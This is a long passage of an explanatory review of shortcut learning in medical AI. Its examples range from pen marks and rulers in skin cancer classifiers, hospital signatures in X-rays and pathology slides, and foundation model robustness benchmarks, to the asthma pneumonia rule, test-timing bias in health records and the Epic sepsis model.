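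The best-known report about rulers comes from Roberto Novoa, who helped develop a skin cancer classifier that Esteva and colleagues published in 2017. According to a press account that Gwern quotes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, dermatologists tended to measure only lesions that concerned them, so the classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Gwern points out that the published paper does not mention the problem, and it is unclear how the team found it or what they did about it.

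Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested pen marks more directly. They ran Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial CNN for detecting skin cancer, on photographs of the same lesions with and without purple ink. The ink increased the probability of a malignant result. Because each pair showed the same lesion, the difference could not have come from inked lesions being more dangerous.

*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions research in which nearby ink caused a model to misclassify several harmless moles, significantly lowering its specificity. The researchers nevertheless kept photographs with surgical marks in their own data. All their lesions were melanomas that needed removal, so their model could not use ink to tell cancers from harmless moles. They acknowledge that ink might still have helped it tell thick melanomas from thin ones if surgeons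 had outlined the more suspicious lesions.

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, found a similar dependence in OpenFlamingo, a publicly available model from 2023 that answers questions about images. For each of about 20,000 words, they estimated how strongly the associated visual concept affected the model's tendency to answer "malignant". "Tattoo" and the name of a purple rash were among the most influential. The photographs that best matched these words showed blue or purple pen marks, so the team suspected that the model was responding to ink.

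To check whether purple dots affected a model's diagnoses, researchers added them to computer-generated pictures of skin. When the prompt contained only the question, the dots made the model more likely to answer "malignant" for both lighter and darker skin. When the prompt also contained example cases, the dots still had this effect for darker skin but not for lighter skin. A test that uses only one prompt could therefore miss a dependence on the dots that appears with another prompt.

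The team also used a model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, and one of the most influential words was "wiring". Images matching the word showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These wires are evidence that a doctor was already concerned about the patient. Janizek and colleagues do not report adding or removing them to confirm the effect.

OpenFlamingo is much older and smaller than current commercial models, so these results do not show how those models would respond. Ranking the words requires access to a model's internal values, which companies rarely provide, but anyone with access to a commercial model could still add ink to a photograph and compare the answers.

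### Whether a doctor's concern is legitimate evidence

Gwern does not think the pen-mark experiment demonstrates a fault. Skin cancer datasets contain inked lesions because dermatologists mark them in practice. A model that treats ink as a sign of a dermatologist's concern may be using good evidence, which would be desirable if it made the model more accurate on real patients. He says the same about rulers, since dermatologists are unlikely to stop measuring worrying lesions. He thinks only a field trial that followed patients until their diagnosis was certain could show that the ink does harm.

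He is right that a changed score does not show that a model performs worse in use. Adding ink to a harmless mole deliberately breaks the link between ink and concern, and how much that matters depends on how often harmless moles carry ink in practice. If people used a model only after dermatologists had marked the lesions, and the dermatologists always marked them the same way, the link would hold in use and the model would not have a tank problem in the strict sense.

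Such a model could still be useless to the dermatologist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dermatologists mark 80% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles, and that a model uses only the ink. Among pairs of one melanoma and one harmless mole, it ranks 64% correctly and ties on another 32%, so its AUC is 0.80 at any hospital where lesions are marked at the same rates. But its AUC is only 0.5 among the marked lesions, and also among the unmarked ones, so it adds nothing for a dermatologist who can already see the ink.

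Suppose a clinic uses the model to decide who should see a dermatologist. Nobody has marked the lesions yet, so every patient gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5. Zech and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they warned that a model could pass external tests and still have little clinical value. Tests on stored photographs would have the same flaw at every hospital, because specialists had already examined those patients.

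Badgeley and colleagues also warn that a doctor who combines a model's score with other knowledge may count the same fact twice. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture, and the model gives a high score only because it has inferred the fall from the X-ray. A doctor who knows about the fall and treats the score as new evidence might triple the odds again. A model that acts alone can benefit from information about the patient and the hospital, and they argue that in this case it does not matter whether anyone knows the model is using it.

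They simulated this by combining the image score with the patient facts as though the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together and 0.79 for the patient facts alone. In this simulation, counting some information twice reduced the benefit of the image score but did not eliminate it. The AUC measures only ranking, so it would not show whether double counting had made the doctor too confident that a patient had a fracture.

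Gwern's field trial would be a good way to settle the question for a particular product, but only if the model saw patients at the same stage of care as it would in use. A trial in which dermatologists marked the lesions first would reveal little about how well a tool works for people who have not seen a dermatologist. An easier first step is to report results separately for patients with and without the trace, and also to compare unmarked melanomas with marked moles.

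His argument is stronger for ink than for drains. A dermatologist marks a lesion before the biopsy result is known, so the ink reflects an expert's opinion about an uncertain diagnosis. But a doctor usually inserts a drain because the diagnosis is already clear, so a model that detects a collapsed lung by its drain is repeating a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

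## Knee X-rays, cancer slides and information no doctor can see

A radiologist who suspects that a network relies on chest drains can check which X-rays show a drain. Doctors cannot make such a check when a network predicts something they cannot see in the image, such as a patient's diet, race or genetic mutations. A correct prediction might rest on a new sign of disease, or only on features of the image that reveal which clinic took it.

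### Beans, beer and knee X-rays

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an NIH-funded research project, to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Nothing in a knee should reveal either habit, but Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, described the networks as surprisingly accurate in an announcement, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. In *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, Alan Fraser (2026) describes the accuracy for beans as moderate.

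According to the researchers, such networks often rely on confounders, such as differences in X-ray equipment or markers of the clinical site. A modest regional difference in diet would be enough for this to work. If two clinics had equal numbers of patients, and 60% avoided beans at one and 40% at the other, a network that recognised only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.60. Some of the accuracy could also come from the patients' bodies. If men in the project drank more beer than women, a network that could distinguish men's knees from women's would predict beer-drinking better than chance. That link might hold elsewhere, but it would not mean that drinking beer changes the knee.

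Fraser warns that a CNN can find chance patterns even in a large set of random numbers. Learning those patterns would be overfitting and would not help the model with held-out X-rays, whereas learning the look of a clinic's images would. He also argues that a model with any real understanding should have been unable to do the bean task. But a person who knew the clinics and the local diets could make the same guesses, so the result is better evidence about the data than about whether the network understands anything.

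The networks could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, they had only marginal success, because a network blocked from using one element would learn another that, in Hill's words, "it previously ignored". The cues probably overlap. A clinic that buys a new machine changes the texture, contrast and labels of its images together, so covering the labels still leaves the texture and contrast. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had stressed careful preparation of X-rays, but the knee study suggests that preparation may achieve little when many cues carry the same information.

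Hill concludes that "the burden of proof just goes way up" for anyone who uses a model to discover new patterns in medicine. Radiologists can detect pneumonia themselves, so they can examine a pneumonia detector's mistakes. But if a network appears to predict future knee pain from an X-ray that looks normal, no expert knows what the sign should look like. Saliency maps don't solve this. The bean predictions came with maps too, which Fraser calls spurious. If the label had been a disease, a map that highlighted part of the joint could easily have looked like a discovery.

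The bean experiment could serve as a control. A team that claims a new sign could train the same network on the same images to predict something that the body part cannot show. If the network predicts both about equally well, the claimed sign could come from the same incidental information. If it fails to predict the control, that gives the claim only limited support, because the disease might be linked to a particular clinic or machine even if the control is not.

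### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and tested them on held-out images and on other hospitals' collections. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays from outside sources, and between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans.

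The team then checked whether facts already known to vary between racial groups could explain the result, by predicting race from those facts without the image.

| What the prediction used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Age and breast density | 0.61 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

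None of these facts predicted nearly as well as the images did, but they are only coarse summaries of the patients. Body mass index is a single number, while an X-ray shows the shape of the whole chest, so the table does not rule out body shape as part of the explanation. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of such features could be partly responsible.

Their attempts to locate the information in the image also failed. The networks still worked after the team removed the brightest areas, where bone appears, and in most cases they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. When the team covered the areas that saliency maps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The networks also worked on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was recognisable. Zech and colleagues had found that most parts of a chest X-ray could reveal its hospital, so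 a signal spread across the image might suggest that these networks were also using traces of the equipment.

Two results count against that explanation. The networks could predict race when trained on images from a single hospital location or a single type of equipment, and they also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. A network that relied on an accident of one hospital's records would be unlikely to pass both tests. A network that relied on a difference in how technicians everywhere image patients of different races could pass them, but Gichoya and colleagues tested for differences in image quality and found none that accounted for the result.

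*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* came to a different conclusion about ultrasound videos of the heart. Its networks predicted age and sex well, including at another institution. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well, and the researchers think the networks made them by detecting known confounders. Both results can be right, because a heart ultrasound may contain less information about race than a chest X-ray. But a network's success at predicting race from one kind of image doesn't show how it does so from another.

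A model's ability to recognise race becomes a tank problem if the model uses race to predict a disease and the link between them is an accident of who attended the hospital. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether disease models use demographic information in this way. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the condition, the demographic attribute, the training method and the settings. To measure how much demographic information each network had kept, they predicted age, sex and race from its internal values, much as Compton and colleagues had predicted the hospital.

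The researchers compared how much demographic information each network had kept with its fairness gap. For diseases, the gap was the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients that the network missed. For the label "no finding", it was the difference in the share of sick patients that the network called healthy. Gaps between the youngest and oldest adults were as large as 30 percentage points. Networks that had kept more of this information tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs.

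The correlations are good evidence that the networks use the information, because storing it without using it should not have made them less fair. But they do not show that every gap comes from an accidental link. If enlarged hearts are more common in old age, a network that uses age will flag more old people, so it will miss fewer enlarged hearts among the old and more among the young. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a correlation with no real clinical basis, and correlations with age often have one. The case for an accidental link is stronger with race, although the frequency of a disease can also differ between racial groups.

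Corrections worked well on data from the training hospital. Uncorrected networks trained to detect an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Methods that gave neglected groups more weight, or that penalised the network for keeping demographic information, could close the gap with little loss of AUC. But for the "no finding" label, the reliability of the predicted probabilities varied more between groups in fairer networks, as one would expect if some of the discarded information had been clinically useful.

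The improvements did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. A network with a higher AUC in Boston usually had a higher AUC elsewhere too, but the same was not always true of fairness. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of condition and demographic attribute. In five, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the relationship was positive but weak. A different network, trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding, was almost equally accurate for sick men and sick women there. In Boston, its rate of wrongly calling sick patients healthy was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men.

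A correction of this kind removes the network's dependence on a demographic attribute as it appears in one hospital's data. It doesn't account for how another hospital's scanners or patients will affect each group. The networks that kept the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals, so it may be better to choose a network by how little of this information it keeps than by its fairness gap at the original hospital.

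### How a slide reveals its hospital

The same problem arises with cancer slides, from which researchers hope networks will detect more than doctors do. Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at a thin slice of tissue under a microscope. Networks trained on scans of these slides can appear to predict a tumour's mutations or how long the patient will live, which pathologists usually cannot tell from the slide.

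Many of these networks learned from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 scanned slides, with genetic and clinical data, to which hundreds of sites contributed tissue. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, examined slides of six cancers from over 3,000 of its patients. They describe several ways in which a slide can carry the signature of the site that submitted it:

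- Preparation: the site freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin and paraffin, and each method leaves its own artefacts.
- Staining: technicians add haematoxylin, which makes cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which makes most of the rest pink. The colours depend on the recipe and on how long each stain stays on the tissue.
- Scanning: scanners differ in calibration, magnification and resolution, and saving the image can add compression artefacts.

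Some of these differences are easy to see. In Camelyon, a public collection of lymph node slides, tissue from one Dutch hospital is markedly more purple than the same kind of tissue from another, as *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates. The patients also differ between sites, and their tumours may too.

Howard and colleagues trained a CNN to identify the submitting site and obtained average AUCs between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences between the sites' patients could not explain most of the CNN's performance. Adjusting the colours to a common standard, or even converting the slides to greyscale, left the AUC above 0.850. These adjustments made the average colours more alike but had little effect on measures of texture.

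The team also created an artificial signature by choosing 23 of 69 breast cancer slides from one hospital as targets and giving them a staining fault. When all 23 had the fault, a network separated them from the others perfectly, and it still reached an AUC of 0.934 after the slides were converted to grey. In other runs, the team varied how many targets had a different tumour type, which mattered much less once the staining fault was common. The experiment shows that staining can overwhelm a biological difference, although an added fault may be more uniform than the variation between real laboratories.

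### Keeping each site in one group

A recognisable site becomes a problem if the outcome is more common there. In the breast cancer data, age, ancestry, tumour type, mutations in the gene TP53 and three-year survival without progression all varied significantly between sites. Researchers usually tested their networks by cross-validation, in which they divide the patients into, say, three groups, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until they have tested on every group. If they divide patients at random, nearly every large site appears in both the training and test data, so a network can score better on the test by learning each site's usual outcome.

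Howard and colleagues proposed keeping all the patients from a site in the same group. But the groups may then have very different proportions of patients with the outcome, which can distort the score. They therefore used quadratic programming, a mathematical method for finding the best arrangement under fixed rules, to make those proportions as equal as possible. For example, if six sites had 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 patients with a mutation, pairing 30 with 5, 25 with 10 and 20 with 15 would put 35 in each of three groups. The method also has to balance the patients without the mutation. It matched the proportions of ordinary cross-validation exactly for 32 of the 58 outcomes the team tested, and left serious imbalances in seven, all in colorectal cancer.

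Keeping sites together lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 outcomes that the networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower score and 20 were no longer detectable.

| Outcome | Cancer | AUC with sites mixed | AUC with sites kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mutation in the gene RHOA | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
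| Rearrangement of the gene ALK | Lung (adenocarcinoma) | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three years without progression | Lung (squamous) | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing tumour | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The scores that fell most were for predicting outcomes with no clear visible basis, which fits the explanation that those predictions had depended on the site. Scores mostly fell little or not at all for features that pathologists can see, such as a tumour's grade or whether a breast cancer began in the ducts or the lobules. Unfamiliar staining can also lower a score by hiding real signs of disease, but that should have harmed every prediction.

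Howard and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the breast cancer slides from the University of Chicago, the only site where most patients had African ancestry. Networks that had trained on other Chicago slides wrongly predicted African ancestry more often than networks that had not. A network would do this if it had learned to associate Chicago's staining with African ancestry. But the sample had only three patients with European ancestry, so all of these errors came from their slides.

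Some of the individual results are also uncertain. An AUC of 0.417 is worse than guessing, and Howard and colleagues note that several of the mutations were rare enough for chance to affect the scores. Their method can also be too strict, since it would reject a real biological sign that happened to occur at only one site. Still, predictions that had already worked in outside collections, including two genetic features of colorectal cancer, also passed the stricter test. The method seems useful for deciding which predictions are worth testing on outside data. It cannot replace that testing, because all the sites belong to TCGA and may share some of its features.

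Colour correction did not hide the site, but it was still useful. With it, the share of outcomes that became undetectable fell from 36% to between 17.5% and 27%, depending on the method. The team suggests that a network is more likely to learn something about the tumour when the staining differences are subtler.

### Biomarkers that occur together

Separating the hospitals does not deal with cues that come from the tumour itself. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, examines networks that predict biomarkers. These are measurable features of a tumour, such as a mutation, that can help doctors choose a treatment. Researchers hope these networks could offer a quick and cheap alternative to laboratory tests. The study used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial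 cancers, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*.

Dawood and colleagues found strong dependencies in the data among biomarkers, and between biomarkers and visible features of the tumour. The networks had learned these signals in combination, so their accuracy for one biomarker varied substantially with the status of the others. Fayyaz Minhas, who led the study, compares this to judging a restaurant by the queue outside, which can be a useful guide but doesn't measure the cooking.

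Like a skin classifier that uses only ink, a network that detected only a visible feature linked to a mutation could have a respectable overall AUC. But it would not help doctors choose a drug for patients whose tumours all had that feature.

Most of these links are probably not tank problems in the strict sense. If two mutations tend to occur together because of how tumours develop, they will also do so at other hospitals, so an external test would not expose the shortcut. A link could also be stronger in the collected data than in ordinary patients, as the link between symptoms and infection was in the Covid-19 recordings, and the extra strength would be an accident of how the data were collected. In both cases, reporting the score separately for patients with and without the related biomarker would reveal the weakness.

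### Foundation models that group slides by hospital

Many pathology tools now start from a foundation model rather than a network trained on photographs. A foundation model is a large network that has already learned from a vast number of tissue images, usually without labels. It turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar patches should get similar embeddings, so a developer needs only a simple classifier and a modest number of labelled slides. Any tool built this way can inherit a site signal from the foundation model.

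De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public foundation models on 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancers and five centres. For every patch, they found its 50 nearest neighbours, the other patches with the most similar embeddings. They divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre, and called the result the robustness index. If patches had on average 30 neighbours with the same cancer and 40 from the same centre, the index would be 0.75.

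Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Each of the five cancers came from a different organ, so in most of these models a patch of breast tissue was more likely to resemble other tissue from the same centre than breast tissue in general.

A model whose embeddings were pure noise would have an index of about 1, because two patches chosen at random from this collection have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre. The index measures whether cancer type or centre is the stronger signal, so it needs to be read alongside the model's accuracy. For example, a simple classifier could still identify the centre from Virchow2's embeddings with about 96% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 79%.

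As with the chest X-rays, information about the hospital can be present without affecting the diagnosis. De Jong and colleagues tested for an effect by examining the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. They looked at the neighbours responsible for each wrong answer. For the two cancers that all five centres had supplied, about 20% of these neighbours would have come from the patch's own centre if the centre made no difference. The share was higher in every model, and for the closest neighbours in Phikon-v2 it was over 95%. Patches that this classifier got wrong because of the centre were also harder for logistic regression, a classifier that can weight some of the numbers in an embedding more than others. The hospital signal therefore contributed to the errors, at least with simple classifiers and single patches. A tool that combined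 thousands of patches from a slide might behave differently.

A larger study followed in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Its benchmark, PathoROB, contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that all 20 foundation models tested had weaknesses, and that the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue. This is a clear example of the tank problem, although we can't tell from one patch how often it happens.

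### Whether larger models have reduced the problem

Larger and more varied training sets seem to make models more robust. In the PathoROB study, larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models that had learned from written reports as well as images. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), citing an earlier account of the same work, gives a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness, with scores ranging from 0.463 to 0.877. These scores appear to use a scale on which 1 means full robustness, so they are not comparable with the ratio that de Jong and colleagues first used. The models also differed in other ways, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of the amount of data. Newer versions are not always better. In the tests by de Jong and colleagues, Virchow2 and UNI2-h improved on their predecessors, but Phikon-v2 scored lower than the original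 Phikon.

Pretraining can also strengthen the site signal. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks with the same design on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Embeddings from the network trained on ordinary photographs predicted the institution with 70% accuracy, while those from the network trained to classify cancers in TCGA predicted it with over 86%. Training on tissue may have made the second network better at recording all the details of a slide, including the ones that reveal its source. A foundation model is even more likely to record them, because training without labels rewards capturing differences between images whether or not they matter medically.

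Models do better when researchers change only the staining or the scanner. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested this on soft tissue tumours and found several foundation models encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This is evidence that a change of laboratory need not ruin a model's predictions. It does not contradict the findings from PathoROB, because a model that tolerates a new stain can still use stain as a cue when one hospital supplies most of the cancers in its training data.

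Targeted training has produced the clearest improvement so far. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes further training that made embeddings less sensitive to stain and scanner. Every model's PathoROB score rose, by between 0.048 and 0.366, and the scores tended towards about 0.9, with only small changes in how well the embeddings separated the biological classes. Models with low initial scores gained the most, so a team may be able to get much of the benefit of a larger model without building one.

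Robustness scores have also become a selling point. Some of the PathoROB researchers work at Aignostics, which promotes its own foundation model with results from the benchmark. Developers who tune their models to a public score may improve it more than they improve performance at an unfamiliar hospital. Researchers could check for this by adapting the experiment that Zech and colleagues ran on chest X-rays. They would train cancer classifiers on data in which one hospital supplies most of the malignant slides, test them on data with the proportions reversed, and compare the loss of accuracy before and after the foundation model's extra training.

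## Hospital records: asthma, test timing and sepsis alerts

Hospital records show what doctors decided and when. A model trained on tables of diagnoses, tests and treatments can therefore predict well from the care a patient received, as an image model can from a chest drain. Acting on its predictions may be dangerous even if they are accurate at many hospitals.

### Asthma and death from pneumonia

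In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the methods produced readable if-then rules, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

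The rule described the data correctly. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. The data included 46 facts about each patient, but none recorded intensive care, so a model could not separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of asthma.

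The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, although nobody could inspect them to check. The team knew several ways to correct that pattern, but it rejected the networks because they might contain similar patterns that it could not see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma was protective, but stored this as a single weight that the team could change.

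Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, 10.9% of whom had died. The model gives each fact about a patient its own risk score, adds scores for ten pairs of facts, and converts the total into a probability. Doctors can view each score as a graph. The model's AUC was 0.86, slightly higher than 0.84 for logistic regression and 0.85 for two less readable methods. Its graph for asthma showed the old pattern.

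The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. A readable model helps only if someone examines it and knows enough medicine to doubt what it shows. Some of the 1990s team's models were readable too, but the team had not noticed either pattern.

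Repairing the model also takes judgement. Caruana and colleagues could delete the asthma score or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, but they could not learn from the data how much to raise it. Removing asthma from the data and retraining might be less effective, because the scores for related facts, such as wheezing, could change to compensate. Nor could they confirm a repair by testing it on held-out patients. Those with asthma had received the same intensive care, so a model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would probably predict their outcomes slightly less accurately.

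### Predicting an outcome and guiding a decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under the care they now receive, but 20% would die if doctors sent them home. For other patients, the figures are 11% and 13%. A model trained on hospital records would predict 5% and 11%, and both predictions would be correct as long as doctors kept treating patients the same way. But if a hospital used the model to send home every group with a predicted risk below 8%, it would send home the patients with asthma. Among 1,000 of them, deaths would rise from 50 to 200.

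The decision depends on how much hospital care reduces each patient's risk. In this example, the reduction is 15 percentage points for patients with asthma and 2 points for the others. The records cannot show this reduction if almost nobody with asthma went home. More records from hospitals with the same practice would not help, and the model would pass an external test at any of those hospitals.

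*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a talk by Caruana, makes the same distinction, noting that patients with asthma have a lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. In his slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he describes the original model as correct for an insurer but says it needs repair before it is used to guide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get, and its forecast does not change that care.

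The asthma pattern is not strictly a tank problem, because it came from sensible medical practice rather than an accident of data collection. But it fails in much the same way. A hospital that acted on the model would withdraw the care that had created the link between asthma and survival, and the link would break.

### What the time of a blood test reveals

The pneumonia model also gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Doctors probably had not ordered the test for patients who looked healthy. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how common such patterns are. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later.

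They first looked only at whether a doctor had ordered each of 272 tests, not at the results. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, the order alone was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were less likely to survive. For the other 22, they were more likely to survive. These 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

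The timing of a test could predict survival better than its result. An abnormal white blood cell count can be a sign of infection or leukaemia, yet patients with a normal count at 4 am were less likely to survive (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient is ill. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the link between the hour of the test and survival.

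Agniel and colleagues also compared models that used the results of two consecutive tests with models that used their timing, including the gap between them. Results, timing or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing did better than the results for 118 of them (68%). The gap between tests contributed a lot to timing's advantage. When the researchers used only one test per patient, which left no gap to measure, timing was the best single predictor for 118 of 248 tests and the result was the best for 126. Timing was therefore about as informative as the result in that comparison, even though it measures nothing in the patient's body.

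The researchers regard this as information worth keeping, because an order at 4 am reflects a doctor's examination and experience, much of which appears nowhere else in the record. But its meaning depends on the hospital's schedule. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests to 4 am, the hour would no longer indicate concern, and a model that relied on it would overestimate the risk for healthy patients. Agniel and colleagues acknowledge that a survival model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied it.

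Some developers now check for this dependence. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) lists tests ordered on suspicion as one source of bias and uses control analyses to measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to the predictions.

### Predicting from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict when given a record of what clinicians did but none of their measurements. They used billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. A bill might show that a patient had aspirin, a heart scan and two troponin tests, which doctors use to look for a heart attack, but not what the tests found. The model was given the charges from the first day in hospital, plus personal details such as age and information from admission. The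 researchers compared it with published models that had used full records, including notes, vital signs and test results.

| Outcome | AUC from first-day charges | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of at least a week | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The billing model achieved between 78% and 89% of the full models' margin over chance. These percentages don't measure how much of the full models' accuracy comes from clinicians' decisions, because personal details and admission information provided most of the signal even without the charges. The two sets of models also used different patients, and the full models came from only two hospitals. Still, the comparison shows that a high AUC is weak evidence that a model has learned anything from a patient's measurements.

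Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues explain how such a model could confuse a doctor. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out because the result is normal. The model still reports a high risk because the doctor ordered the test. If the doctor then looks for an explanation for the high risk, the patient may have unnecessary tests.

They think these models would still be useful for planning. A hospital administrator can use the doctors' suspicions as evidence of how many beds and nurses the hospital will need next week. They argue that a model meant to help a doctor with an individual patient should have to outperform predictions based on clinicians' actions alone.

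### Sepsis alerts before and after doctors act

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff if the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the study covered 27,697 patients and found the model less effective than the hospital's doctors had thought. The researchers defined sepsis by official diagnostic criteria, whereas Epic based its definition on treatment and care. A model trained on Epic's definition would learn to predict when doctors treat sepsis, and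 the orders that precede treatment would predict that treatment very well.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this possibility on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the diagnostic criteria. They then evaluated the Epic model on three periods and, for two of them, also evaluated a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, but no doctors' orders.

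| Scores counted | AUC of Epic model | Share of sepsis cases it flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | AUC of comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | not given |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

Before the first order, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so an alert carried almost no information. The AUC was 0.53 for all scores before a blood culture and 0.61 for all scores before an order for fluids. Doctors often order a culture because they strongly suspect an infection, so the culture order is a likely cue.

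Some of the fall has other causes. The model has less data early in a stay. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 on meeting the criteria. The scoring method may also matter. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score from the period they counted, but they report treatment times only for patients with sepsis, so other patients' scores were apparently counted up to discharge. A patient with more scores has more chances of a high one. If scores were random and independent, a patient with sepsis who had 6 scores would have a higher maximum than a patient without sepsis who had 12 only one time in three, giving an AUC of 0.33. Scores from the same patient are usually similar, so the real effect would be smaller, but it could push a weak model's AUC below 0.5.

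The comparison model is useful because it had the same disadvantages. Its AUC fell by 0.09 when the researchers excluded the period after the first order, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The extra 0.06 is the best evidence in the study that the Epic model, whose inputs included antibiotics, relied on clinicians' actions. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, says only that her team "suspect" the data encode clinicians' suspicion, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

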